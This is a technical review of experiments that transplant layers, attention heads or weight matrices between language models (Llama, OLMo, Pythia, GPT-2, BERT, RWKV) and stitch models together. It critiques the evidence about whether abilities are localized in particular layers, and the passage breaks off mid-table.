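### A math model with another model's outer layers

Transplants can also combine two skills. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English math problems and others on general, non-math instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the bottom three to five layers of the math-tuned model, and up to two at the top, with the corresponding layers from a language-tuned model. They reasoned that the outer layers translate between the target language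 and an internal representation close to English, while the middle layers do the math.

The scores below are average accuracies on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems translated into each language:

| Language | Original Llama | Language model | Math model | All weights averaged | Layers swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
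| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The layer-swapped models scored higher than both parent models in Swahili and Telugu, where Llama was weakest. They scored slightly below the math model in Bengali and four points below it in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute the Japanese result partly to weak Japanese models. Their abstract gives an average advantage of 10%, but in this table the swapped models and the math models have the same mean score over the four languages, about 32.7. Choosing the best of several configurations improves the results but still leaves Japanese below the math model.

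The step that led to the method is more informative about modularity. When the researchers reset the first five and last two layers of their math models to the original weights, the models kept their improvement, so what those layers had learned was not needed for math.

That result lacked a control, because resetting any seven layers might have been harmless. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) includes one. Averaged over four models, fine-tuning on English math raised the English MGSM score from 78.4% to 80.1%. Resetting the bottom eight and top four layers lowered it to 79.8%, while resetting the middle layers instead lowered it to 78.9%. The fine-tuned middle layers alone thus kept about four fifths of the gain, and the fine-tuned outer layers alone kept less than a third. However, the middle contains more layers.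 The whole gain is also only 1.7 points, and Bandarkar and Peng acknowledge that effects this small may not be statistically significant.

### Swaps that are hard to interpret

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped blocks of layers between base models and their fine-tuned versions in the OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They describe an inverted U, in which swapping middle blocks can help performance and swapping blocks at either end harms it. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a middle block from the fine-tuned model raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.003, while the first fifth of the layers lowered it by 0.001 and the last fifth by 0.002.

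These changes affect one to three answers per thousand. The researchers say the pattern recurs across models and datasets, and suggest that the effects are small because the two checkpoints represent text so similarly. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the checkpoints' CKA similarity stays above 0.98 until the last few layers, so swapping layers between them is a weak test of whether layers keep their function.

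Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied individual weight matrices, such as a layer's query map or one of its feed-forward maps, in a method they call "model transplant". They ranked the matrices by how much their average activation differed between the two models, then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from the model with the higher score to the other. They report that the recipient reached up to twice its original accuracy in transplants between two generations of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, and up to 2.33 times in transplants between Google's Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version.

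The multiples are large because the baselines are very low. On the 50-problem test, the doubling is a rise from three correct answers (6%) to six (12%), with the model limited to 32 tokens, too few for most worked solutions. The 2.33-fold gain is a rise from three correct answers to seven. Both figures are the best of the five transplant sizes. With 512 tokens, enough for the Phi models to write out their solutions, the best transplant raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, a gain of two problems.

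Gemma's score may have risen because the model formatted its answers correctly more often, rather than because it got better at math. The scoring accepts only answers in a particular boxed format, and a base model without instruction tuning often ignores requests to use one. Yoon and colleagues conclude that useful computation happens in a sparse set of modules, but they don't compare the matrices they selected with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

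### Why shared ancestry helps

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. To map the changes in their models, Bandarkar and colleagues used thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.00002 for the average change per weight, while the weights of such models are typically around 0.01. Adding a transition zone of averaged layers wherever a language layer met a math layer made no significant difference, although they had expected to need one. They attribute this to the short training and think longer training would make a transition zone necessary.

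The second reason is that siblings inherit the coordinates of the residual stream. If fine-tuning had rotated the stream, rotating it back before the transplanted layers should change how well they work. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this by fitting the best rotation between base and instruction-tuned models from five families, and found almost no difference. The measured value was 1.609 without the correction and 1.615 with it.

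To a first approximation, a model's output responds linearly to small changes in its weights, so the effects of small updates in different layers add up. If that held exactly, a donor layer would make the same contribution in any sibling. Bandarkar and Peng use this linearity to explain why swapping layers works so smoothly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a related use, in which researchers fit an update on a base model and add it to the instruction-tuned version. The recipient also keeps its own update, so its weights become θ₀ + a + b, the base weights plus both updates.

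Zhou measured how far real models depart from additivity. The experiment runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model and a fine-tuned descendant, dividing the stack at about 60% of its depth. At the first token where the two models disagree, it records the logit (the raw score before the softmax) of the descendant's choice minus that of the base model's choice. Swapping in the descendant's upper layers should raise this margin. The question is whether it rises as much above the base model's lower layers as above the descendant's own:

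| Descendant | Rise above the base model's lower layers | Rise above its own lower layers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMath2, on math prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Instruction-tuned models, average of five families | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

The upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on math, are fully effective on vectors from a model without that training, but the upper layers of the instruction-tuned models keep less than a third of their effect. Both results come from related models with aligned coordinates, so shared ancestry alone doesn't ensure that layers keep their function when copied.

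A controlled experiment suggests part of the reason. Zhou trained pairs of models to produce identical responses in four formats. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary words, the other as a made-up code such as "DAX". The codes increased the model's dependence on its own lower layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Presumably a base model's lower layers already process ordinary requests in a form the new upper layers can use, but have never learned to recognize the code.

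Shared ancestry helps less after long further pretraining. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA matrices on Qwen2-7B and added them to Qwen2.5-7B, which they describe as an update of the same model by continued pretraining. Accuracy on the math test GSM8K was 81% in the old model but 40% in the new one, where matrices trained on the new model itself reached 85%. Matrices trained for writing code still worked after the move, scoring 76% on one coding test in the new model, up from 63%.

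Gu and colleagues found that attention activations looked similar in the two versions, while feed-forward activations had shifted. When they randomly masked feed-forward outputs during the LoRA training, the transferred matrices scored 85% on GSM8K. This suggests that the matrices trained without masking depended on details of the old feed-forward networks. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly reports that instruction tuning changed feed-forward weights more than attention weights in three Llama models.

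### Does a successful transplant show where an ability is stored?

Much of the evidence is consistent with the idea that the layers copied by Lee and colleagues contain the donor's reasoning ability. The effect depends on position and grows with overlap. It is also fairly specific. In five of the six sets, the donor was 8 to 22 points better than the recipient at answering trivia questions, but copying the layers transferred little of that advantage. Different abilities also seem to depend on different layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. It found that a change in how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text came from the early layers, while an improvement in judging negated statements came from the middle layers.

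But position can matter for another reason. A transplant adds the donor's skill and also disrupts the recipient, and the disruption varies with depth. Lee and colleagues tested 13 positions in OLMo 3 7B, copying seven layers at a time from the model at the end of its supervised reasoning training into the base model. The base model solved 34.7 of 87 problems on average. These are some of the scores after a transplant:

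| Layers copied | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| 0–6 | 22.3 |
| 8–14 (the span they studied) | 41.7 |
| 14–20 | 43.0 |
| 22–28 | 44.7 |
| 24–30 | 12.3 |

Ten of the 13 positions helped, and three did better than layers 8–14. The differences among the good positions may be noise, because the unaltered base model solved 30, 39 and 35 problems in its three runs. The drop from 44.7 to 12.3 when the window moves up by two layers is far too large to be noise. But it is weak evidence about where reasoning ability is located, because the two windows share five of their seven layers. More likely, most of the layers learned something useful, and the model works badly when layers near either end are replaced with another checkpoint's.

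A control transplant would help separate the effect of transferred reasoning skill from the disruption caused by swapping layers. It would copy layers at the same positions from a sibling checkpoint trained equally long on something other than reasoning. If the control hurts performance as much as the real transplant in the first and last layers and doesn't improve it in the middle layers, the experimenter can subtract the control's effect from the real transplant's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that isolating changes specific to reasoning would need matched comparisons with other kinds of training.

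Another problem is how much the recipient contributes. On the 413 held-out problems, the Llama donor scored 86.0% and the recipient 50.1%. Copying a quarter of the layers raised the recipient to 53.8%, closing a tenth of the gap. Copying a quarter of the layers in Qwen 7B closed about a fifth of the gap, and copying 15% in Qwen 14B closed about a sixth. We would expect gains of roughly this size or larger if the ability were spread evenly over the stack and the effects of layers added up, so these results are not evidence that the ability is concentrated in the chosen span.

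The Ministral donors had hardly any advantage to transfer. The 8B and 14B donors scored lower than their recipients on the held-out problems, yet the 8B recipient still improved. On AIME, all three Ministral recipients also improved on problems that neither they nor their donors had solved. Lee and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each transplant moved the recipient's token predictions toward the donor's on the donor's own solutions. In Ministral 8B and 14B, the predictions moved further from the donor's. The improvement in these models must come from the combination of new and old layers. The copied span may have improved the recipient's use of skills it already had.

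Finally, a span can be enough to transfer an ability without being the only place that supports it. Lee and colleagues showed this with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with further training on medicine. They copied its layers 13–18 into the parent model, then did the reverse:

| Transplant of layers 13–18 | Accuracy on medical exam questions |
| --- | --- |
| Medical layers into the parent | 63.2% → 69.6% |
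| Parent's layers into the medical model | 73.0% → 73.8% |

Copying layers 13–18 from the medical model into the other model closed about two thirds of the gap between them, which is the paper's best evidence that medical knowledge is concentrated in a few layers. But the medical model did no worse when those layers were replaced with the other model's, so its remaining layers must have learned enough to compensate. Either transplant alone might have misled the researchers, the first into locating medical knowledge in layers 13–18 and the second into ruling those layers out.

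It is therefore important to test both directions and make enough random comparisons. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) is a good example, although it exchanges attention patterns rather than weights between checkpoints. The researchers first gave a model its own patterns back and confirmed that its output stayed the same to four decimal places. Exchanging the patterns of a band of middle layers then gave transfer scores of 0.61 to 0.73 in two model families. In each family, 20 random sets of six layers from outside the implicated layers all scored below 0.3. An earlier version of this control mistakenly let six of eight random sets overlap the implicated layers, which would have understated how much the middle band differed from other layers.

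## Do layers transfer between training stages or separately trained models?

The models that Lee, Bandarkar and their colleagues combined all started from the same finished pretrained model. Two checkpoints from one pretraining run can differ far more, since the earlier one may have learned very little, but both started from the same random weights. Separate runs usually start from different random weights.

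### Returning one layer to an earlier checkpoint

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. They then returned one layer of the finished network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint:

θ_d(T) ← θ_d(τ)

Here θ_d(t) is the weights of layer d after t passes, T is the end of training, and τ is an earlier point. The other layers kept their final weights, and the researchers did no further training. This operation is layer rewinding, although they call it re-initialization. At τ = 0, the layer returns to the random weights it had before training. They call a layer critical if the network then fails, and ambient if accuracy hardly changes.

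In a plain network with three layers of 256 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the later layers were ambient. But replacing any layer's weights with new random ones from the same distribution reduced accuracy to chance.

Neither set of random weights contains anything learned from data, so the difference must come from the other layers, which had adapted to the original random weights during training and could work only with those. An ambient layer is therefore not necessarily portable, because the other layers may depend on its exact weights.

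Residual networks, which have skip connections like a transformer's, differed in that most of their ambient blocks also tolerated new random weights, probably because the skip connection carries most of the signal past them. The critical blocks tended to be the first in each stage of the network, where the skip connection also changes the size of the data. In a 152-layer network, resetting one of the other blocks to its initial weights raised the error on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. In a 50-layer network, the error rose from 34.7% to 38.5%.

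Resetting all the ambient layers at once did not work well, but Zhang and colleagues found another grouping that let them reset about half of the 152-layer network together. So whether a layer can be rewound depends on which other layers have changed. None of these networks uses attention, but researchers have since also rewound layers in translation transformers.

### Moving an attention head from late to early training

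In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin moved a component in the opposite direction, from the end of training to near the start. They studied prompts that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to predict the recipient's name, "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models usually score "John" higher. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text were improving.

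By the end of training, one attention head in layer 8 does much to correct this. From the last word of the prompt, it puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At step 2,000, the same head puts less than 1% of its attention there.

Dahiya and Blondin used two operations to test whether the mature head could help the early model:

- An **activation graft** copies the head's output. The mature model processes the prompt, and the experimenter inserts the resulting vector into the early model at the same place.
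- A **parameter transplant** copies the head's weights: its query, key, value and output maps. The early model then runs normally, and the head computes a new output from the early model's own residual stream.

The graft tests only whether the rest of the early model can use the head's output. The transplant also tests whether the head can extract the information it needs from an unfamiliar residual stream, so it is the better test of whether a component is self-contained.

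The table shows the transplant results. The score is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, so a positive score means the model assigns the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one.

| Pythia model | Early checkpoint | Early checkpoint with mature head | Final checkpoint | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% |
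| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% |

The transplant raised the share of prompts with the correct preference to 69%, 89% and 81%.

As a control, the researchers transplanted a random bundle of eight other mature heads, which closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so mature weights don't automatically help. This control is lenient, though, because it excluded the 20 heads that contribute most to predicting the correct name. In another control, they multiplied the early head's output by up to 16, and the 160M model still chose correctly on only 36% of prompts, so the early head was not a weak version of the mature one.

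Copying the output helped less than copying the weights. In the 160M model, the graft raised the score by 0.58 and the transplant by 1.60. In the 410M model, they raised it by 0.75 and 2.58. The transplanted head may have done better because it could adjust its output to the early model's stream, while the grafted output had been computed for a different stream. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two results as answers to different questions and don't compare their sizes.

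A head from step 143,000 can work at step 2,000 only if the earlier checkpoint already encodes names and positions in much the same way as the later one. The stream's coordinates therefore seem to settle, at least partly, within the first 1.4% of training. A whole layer would be harder to transplant, because its dozen or so heads and its feed-forward network all need suitable input. The measurements also cover only one narrow task, and a transplant that improves the score on that task could still make ordinary text prediction worse.

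Dahiya and Blondin also looked at two GPT-2 models trained separately from different starting points. Both eventually developed a head in layer 10 that suppresses the repeated name, but it was head 10 in the first model and head 7 in the second. Copying head 10 from the first model over head 10 of the second would overwrite a head that does something else and leave the second model's suppressing head in place.

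### Two models with exchanged coordinates

A similar problem affects the residual stream itself. Suppose that two models each have a stream of only two numbers and a single layer. Model B does exactly what model A does, but stores the two numbers in the opposite order. The last column shows what happens when someone copies A's layer into B:

| | Model A | Model B | Model B with A's layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
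| Stream before the layer | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| What the layer does | Adds twice the first number to the second | Adds twice the second number to the first | Adds twice the first number to the second |
| Stream after the layer | (3, 7) | (7, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Number used as the output | Second | First | First |
| Output | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The two original models always give the same output. The copied layer performs its calculation correctly, but on the wrong number, and it writes the result somewhere model B never reads. The output of 1 is what model B would give with no layer at all, so an experimenter couldn't tell from the output alone whether the copied layer was useless or merely incompatible.

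Swapping the two numbers before the copied layer and swapping them back afterward solves the problem. The first swap turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), the layer turns that into (3, 7), and the second swap gives (7, 3). One can also build the swaps into the weights. If A's layer computes its contribution with the matrix W, and the matrix P swaps the two numbers, then B's layer uses PWPᵀ.

Real layers also have internal orderings. For example, renumbering the hidden units of a feed-forward network doesn't change what the network computes as long as both of its linear maps use the new numbering. These orderings move with the layer, so they cause no trouble in a transplant. The stream's ordering doesn't move with the layer, because every layer adds its output to the same stream and the whole model must therefore use one ordering from the embedding to the output, as Verma and Elbayad explain in *Merging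 Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024).

Separately trained networks can represent the same data in different coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, trained the same small network several times to compress each image of a digit into two numbers. The maps of the digits looked like rotated or mirrored versions of one another, with roughly the same distances between images. They also compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. When they described each word by its similarity to 300 reference words instead of its raw coordinates, the average rose to 0.86.

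Descriptions of this kind let parts of different networks work together without a trained map between them. But an ordinary transformer layer can't use these descriptions because it takes raw coordinates as input.

### Aligning BERT models from different seeds

Verma and Elbayad tried to undo such reorderings in BERT. They used five versions of the base model that differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. For each of the ten pairs, they ran about 100,000 sentences from books through both models and matched the hidden units whose activations were most strongly correlated. For attention, they found the best matching of units for every possible pair of heads, then chose the pairing of heads with the highest total correlation. Finally, they averaged the weights of the two models.

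When the two models were averaged in equal shares, aligning their feed-forward and attention units first made perplexity on hidden tokens almost seven times lower than plain averaging did, but the averaged models were still very poor. The loss barrier is the greatest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average loss of its two parents. It was 4.31 when the feed-forward units were aligned and attention was averaged without alignment, and 3.71 when the attention heads were aligned too. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a barrier of 3.71 means a perplexity about 40 times that of the parents. Even after alignment, the average correlation between matched units never exceeded 0.3.

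The result for the residual stream is more relevant to moving layers. When Verma and Elbayad reordered only the stream's coordinates, every ordering they learned gave a barrier above 7.3, compared with 4.95 when they left the order unchanged. They attribute this to the need for one ordering throughout the model. Another possible reason is that the two models' streams differ by a rotation, which would make each coordinate in one stream a mixture of many coordinates in the other. Reordering can't undo that mixing.

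However, averaging is a much stricter test than a transplant, because every unit has to match its counterpart. In Garcia's experiment on GPT-2-Medium, layers 4 and 5 could stand in for each other, but their average worked very badly. The poor results for merged BERT models therefore don't show that a whole BERT layer would fail in a model trained from another seed if its inputs and outputs were translated correctly.

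### The vocabulary as a shared reference

If two models use the same vocabulary, it offers a way to translate between their streams without any training. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, multiplied a vector from one model's stream by that model's embedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then used the other model's embedding matrix in reverse to turn these scores into a vector for its stream. The whole translation is one matrix,

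K = E_A E_B⁺,

where E_A and E_B are the two embedding matrices and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse.

The researchers fine-tuned the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then fed these layers translated vectors from the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, which had not been fine-tuned for this task. In three of 11 runs with different random seeds, accuracy reached about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other eight runs did not clearly beat guessing. The three runs succeeded when the vectors came from GPT-2-Medium's top layers. This makes sense because GPT-2 uses its embedding matrix to turn the final stream into predictions, so vectors near the top should be easiest to express as scores over the vocabulary.

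This is weak evidence that layers can transfer between runs, but the successes are hard to dismiss because the translation was fixed in advance and could not learn the task.

Dar and colleagues also compared BERT models trained from different seeds. They expressed each layer's weights as scores over the vocabulary and looked for the best one-to-one matching between the layers of two models. Layers at the same depth tended to match. When they compared the raw weights instead, the matching looked random. This suggests that separate training runs produce similar layers at similar depths, but represented in different coordinates.

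### Layers from a story model in models of code

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), a study of language models and the brain, included a transplant between separately trained models without any translation. Parra trained 25 models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All used the same tokenizer. Parra then copied parts of a story model into one model of each kind of code.

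Parra recorded each model's activations on English sentences and fitted a regression to predict the brain activity of people reading the same sentences. The accuracy of these predictions, rather than perplexity, was the measure used to compare models. On the main set of 243 sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.122 for story models, 0.069 for code models and 0.064 for untrained models with random weights.

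Copying a single layer or only the embeddings changed almost nothing. Parra measured the effect at every later depth in all four code models, which gave 360 comparisons. Only two showed a statistically significant change, both in the machine-code model and in opposite directions.

Parra warns that single layers may still carry something useful despite this result, because a copied layer receives a residual stream whose coordinates and statistics differ from those it was trained with. In the example with two numbers, for instance, an incompatible layer had the same effect on the output as no layer.

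The result also does not show that the layers were compatible. The code models scored barely higher than untrained ones before the transplant, so a copied layer could have ruined their processing without lowering the score much. The measure can still detect a transplant that brings in the story model's advantage.

Larger transplants were more informative. At layer 9, where the story model scored 0.114, Parra compared copying layers with and without the story model's embeddings:

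| Copied from the story model | Score at layer 9 |
| --- | --- |
| All 12 layers, without the embeddings | About 0.07 in three code models, −0.01 in the assembly model |
| The first 4 layers, with the embeddings | About 0.114 in all four code models |
| All 12 layers, with the embeddings | 0.114 (the model is now identical to the donor) |

In the first row, all 12 story layers are present in their original order and only the embeddings come from another model, yet the advantage disappears. So even a complete stack of layers can depend on receiving its input in the right coordinates.

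In the second row, the model's own later layers lie between the copied story layers and the measurement. The skip connections carry the story layers' output upward whether or not the later layers use it, and because Parra fitted a new regression in each case, the regression could recover that output in any coordinates. The second row therefore doesn't show that code layers can process the output of story layers.

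Different coordinates may not be the only obstacle. Parra also measured similarity with CKA, which ignores rotations. From layer 4 upward, similarity averaged about 0.90 among story models and roughly 0.4 less between story and code models. The two kinds seem to organize English sentences differently, so a rotation alone probably couldn't make their layers compatible. Parra notes that without a trained map between the models, one can't tell from a failed transplant whether the layers are incompatible or simply have nothing useful to transfer.

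### Stitching language models together

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a trained map, called a stitch, to join the lower layers of one language model to the upper layers of a different-sized model from the same family. The stitch is affine, h ↦ hP + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. They trained it to reproduce the vectors that the upper layers normally receive, not to predict the next token. At the same time, they trained a second map in the opposite direction, with a penalty if applying one map after the other failed to restore the original vector.

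The table shows the loss on web text.

| Lower layers from | Upper layers from | Loss of first model alone | Loss of second model alone | Loss of stitched model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
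| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

The best result is in the first row, where a model combining the first six layers of GPT-2 small with the last 14 of GPT-2 medium predicts text almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. A frozen stack of 14 layers can therefore work on vectors from a separately trained model after a simple linear translation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stitched models perform close to the originals and that the weaker model sets the limit. The other rows fit this less well. Stitching from the smaller Gemma to the larger one gave about twice the perplexity of the weaker model, and in the remaining four cases perplexity was 23% to 84% higher than the weaker model's. The pairs were also favourable, because the models in each family were trained on similar data and the researchers chose the depths where the two streams were most alike.

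In *NinaXander* (September 2026), Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues stitched a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia together with RWKV, which has a different architecture. RWKV is a recurrent model that summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of attending to each of them. Both models have 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer. The researchers placed a small nonlinear network between the models and trained it to encode both models' vectors in a common form and decode them again.

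The table gives accuracy on two sets of science questions, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 RWKV layers | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| 17 Pythia layers, then 15 RWKV layers | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 Pythia layers | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 25 RWKV layers, then 7 Pythia layers | 47.0% | 51.1% |

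Every combination did worse than Pythia alone, but all were far above chance. The RWKV layers contributed to this accuracy, because when the researchers sent the output of Pythia's first five layers straight to its output head, accuracy was only 26.8% and 30.5%.

Text prediction worsened more. On Wikipedia articles, the combination that starts with five Pythia layers had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. Part of this increase came from the connecting network, which was trained only on instructions and answers. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity to 21.7. Even without a change of model, passing RWKV's vectors through the connecting network after the 25th layer and back into RWKV lowered accuracy to 52.2% and 57.9%.

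The experiment gives little support to the idea that layers at the same depth naturally correspond across architectures. Before training the connecting network, Kotama and colleagues compared every pair of layers across the two models. The average CKA similarity was 0.05 for layers at the same depth and 0.03 for all other pairs. The close match they later measured at equal depths came from training the network on those pairs.

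### Can a stitch create the match it is meant to detect?

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg argue that a successful stitch may be weak evidence that two models work alike. They build on experiments by Smith and colleagues, who successfully stitched together networks that rely on different features of an image, and even stitched image models to birdsong models.

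One of the new experiments shows how this can happen. The researchers trained one network to classify ordinary photographs and another to classify the same photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The second network learned little except to look for the pixel, and did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. Yet when the researchers stitched its deeper layers to the upper part of the first network, the combined network's answers closely matched the first network's. Although one network identifies a cat by its shape and the other by a pixel, by that depth both represent little more than the image's class, so the stitch only has to translate one network's representation of "cat" into the other's.

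A stitch can even use information that neither network had learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined two networks trained on images without the coloured pixels, then trained the stitch on images that contained them, and the stitch learned to rely on the pixels.

In their stricter test, they start with random noise for each training photograph and adjust it until the lower network produces almost the same internal vector as it does for the photograph. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, using the upper network's own response to them as the target. If the two networks discard the same details, the upper network also responds to each artificial image much as it does to the original, and the stitch learns a translation that works on real photographs. Otherwise, the stitch learns the wrong translation. In the pixel experiment, agreement quickly fell to chance.

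The objection also applies to the language-model experiments. Kotama and colleagues point out that they didn't train their connecting network on the task, and Balogh and Jelasity had found that stitches trained to match vectors are more reliable than stitches trained on the task. But in the pixel experiments, stitches trained to match vectors also used the new pixels and produced high similarity.

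Predicting the next token among tens of thousands probably leaves less room for such shortcuts than choosing among ten kinds of image. But a good linear fit between two language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because when Kotama and colleagues compared all pairs of layers, a linear map from one model's vectors accounted for 62–94% of the variance in the other's, whichever two layers they chose. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted and tested each map on the same text. Athanasiadis and colleagues applied the stricter test only to image classifiers. It would be harder to run on language models, because researchers can't adjust a sentence as gradually as an image's pixels.

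## Does bidirectional attention make layers harder to separate?

Most of the language models in the experiments so far are decoder-only. Al-Zuraiqi also tried the transplant method on BERT and got much worse results. Al-Zuraiqi attributes this to bidirectional attention, suggesting that it creates denser dependencies between layers, which make a single layer harder to extract and reuse. This complements the causal attention hypothesis, that left-to-right processing makes a decoder's layers predictable enough to move.

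If bidirectional attention does make layers harder to separate, findings about GPT-2 and Llama may not carry over to encoders, and modular layers would be a side effect of generating text from left to right.

### The BERT result

Al-Zuraiqi tested BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and calls the experiment preliminary. Perplexity was 3.00 with the donor, 36% higher than the 2.21 with LoRA. Perplexity was 2.86 when the donor was inserted at position 4 and 106.2 at position 1. The variance across positions was 2,302.6, compared with 0.058 to 5.94 for the three decoder-only models. Al-Zuraiqi treats this contrast as confirmation of the hypothesis.

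A single bad score is enough to produce a variance of this size. If one of m scores exceeds the others by d, and the others are all equal, the variance is d²(m − 1)/m². Here d is 106.2 − 2.86 = 103.34:

| Positions tested | Scores | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 106.2 and two of 2.86 | 2,373 |
| 4 | 106.2 and three of 2.86 | 2,002 |
| 5 | 106.2 and four of 2.86 | 1,709 |

(The variance here divides by m rather than m − 1, because only division by m fits the scores published for GPT-2.) Al-Zuraiqi doesn't list the positions tested on BERT. If there were three, a third score of about 6 would give a variance of 2,302.6. If there were four, as for GPT-2, a second position must also have had a bad score, about 90 if the remaining one was near 3.

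The ratio of worst to best perplexity is a fairer measure than variance. For BERT the ratio is 37, which means an extra loss of 3.6 per predicted token. The extra loss for GPT-OSS, the most sensitive of the decoder-only models, is 1.36. BERT is still the most sensitive of the four models, but its extra loss is 2.7 times that of GPT-OSS, while its variance is about 1,760 times as large.

BERT's failure at position 1 is surprising because GPT-2 got its best score there. Al-Zuraiqi explained GPT-2's score by saying that donors trained on embeddings suit early layers. If BERT's donor had the same training, it should have done well at position 1 too. By Al-Zuraiqi's usual rule, the donor's layers came from position 4, so the bad score at position 1 probably came from a displaced transplant and the good score from an in-place one. But a failed training run would look the same. Al-Zuraiqi reports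 no repeated runs for BERT, and repeating position 1 with a few random seeds to check this would take little compute.

### What the causal mask restricts

The causal mask stops a token from drawing on later tokens, which limits the links between tokens within a layer. For n tokens, it allows n(n + 1)/2 links, counting each token's link to itself, while bidirectional attention allows n². At 156 tokens, the average length of Al-Zuraiqi's samples, bidirectional attention allows about twice as many links (24,336 against 12,246).

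Neither number measures connections between layers. In both kinds of model, layer 7's only input is the residual stream, so layers 0 to 6 can affect it only through that stream. Removing the causal mask doesn't add a new connection between layers 3 and 7.

The hypothesis looks better when several layers run in a row, because the factor of two compounds. Information can pass from one token to a second in one layer, and from the second to a third in the next. Over three layers, bidirectional attention allows n⁴ such routes in a text of n tokens. Causal attention allows only the routes that never go backward in the text, about n⁴/24 of them when the text is long. With 156 tokens, there are 592 million routes under bidirectional attention and 26 million under causal attention.

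*ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the mask matters more when layers are combined. It compares encoders and decoders that differ only in the mask, using the last token's vector to predict the next token. With a single layer, the two are equivalent, because the last token can attend to the whole text either way. *ENTP* proves that with two or more layers, each design can compute some functions that the other can't compute exactly.

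Bidirectional attention gives tokens more routes to influence each other, but this does not necessarily make layers more dependent on each other. Attention weights sum to 1 whether attention is causal or bidirectional, so each token takes in a weighted average, and adding routes makes the typical route weaker. A causal mask also does little to protect against a displaced layer. It stops a disturbance at one token from spreading to earlier tokens, but a displaced layer changes those earlier tokens' vectors directly.

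Two layers are harder to separate when one changes the other's contribution more, as measured by g_j(x + g_i(x)) − g_j(x). The size of this change depends on the trained weights, so experimenters have to measure it and can't determine it by counting attention links.

### Other differences between BERT and GPT-2

Even if BERT's layers really are harder to move, Al-Zuraiqi's comparison can't identify the cause, because the two models differ in several ways:

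| Difference | GPT-2 | BERT | Possible effect on the transplant |
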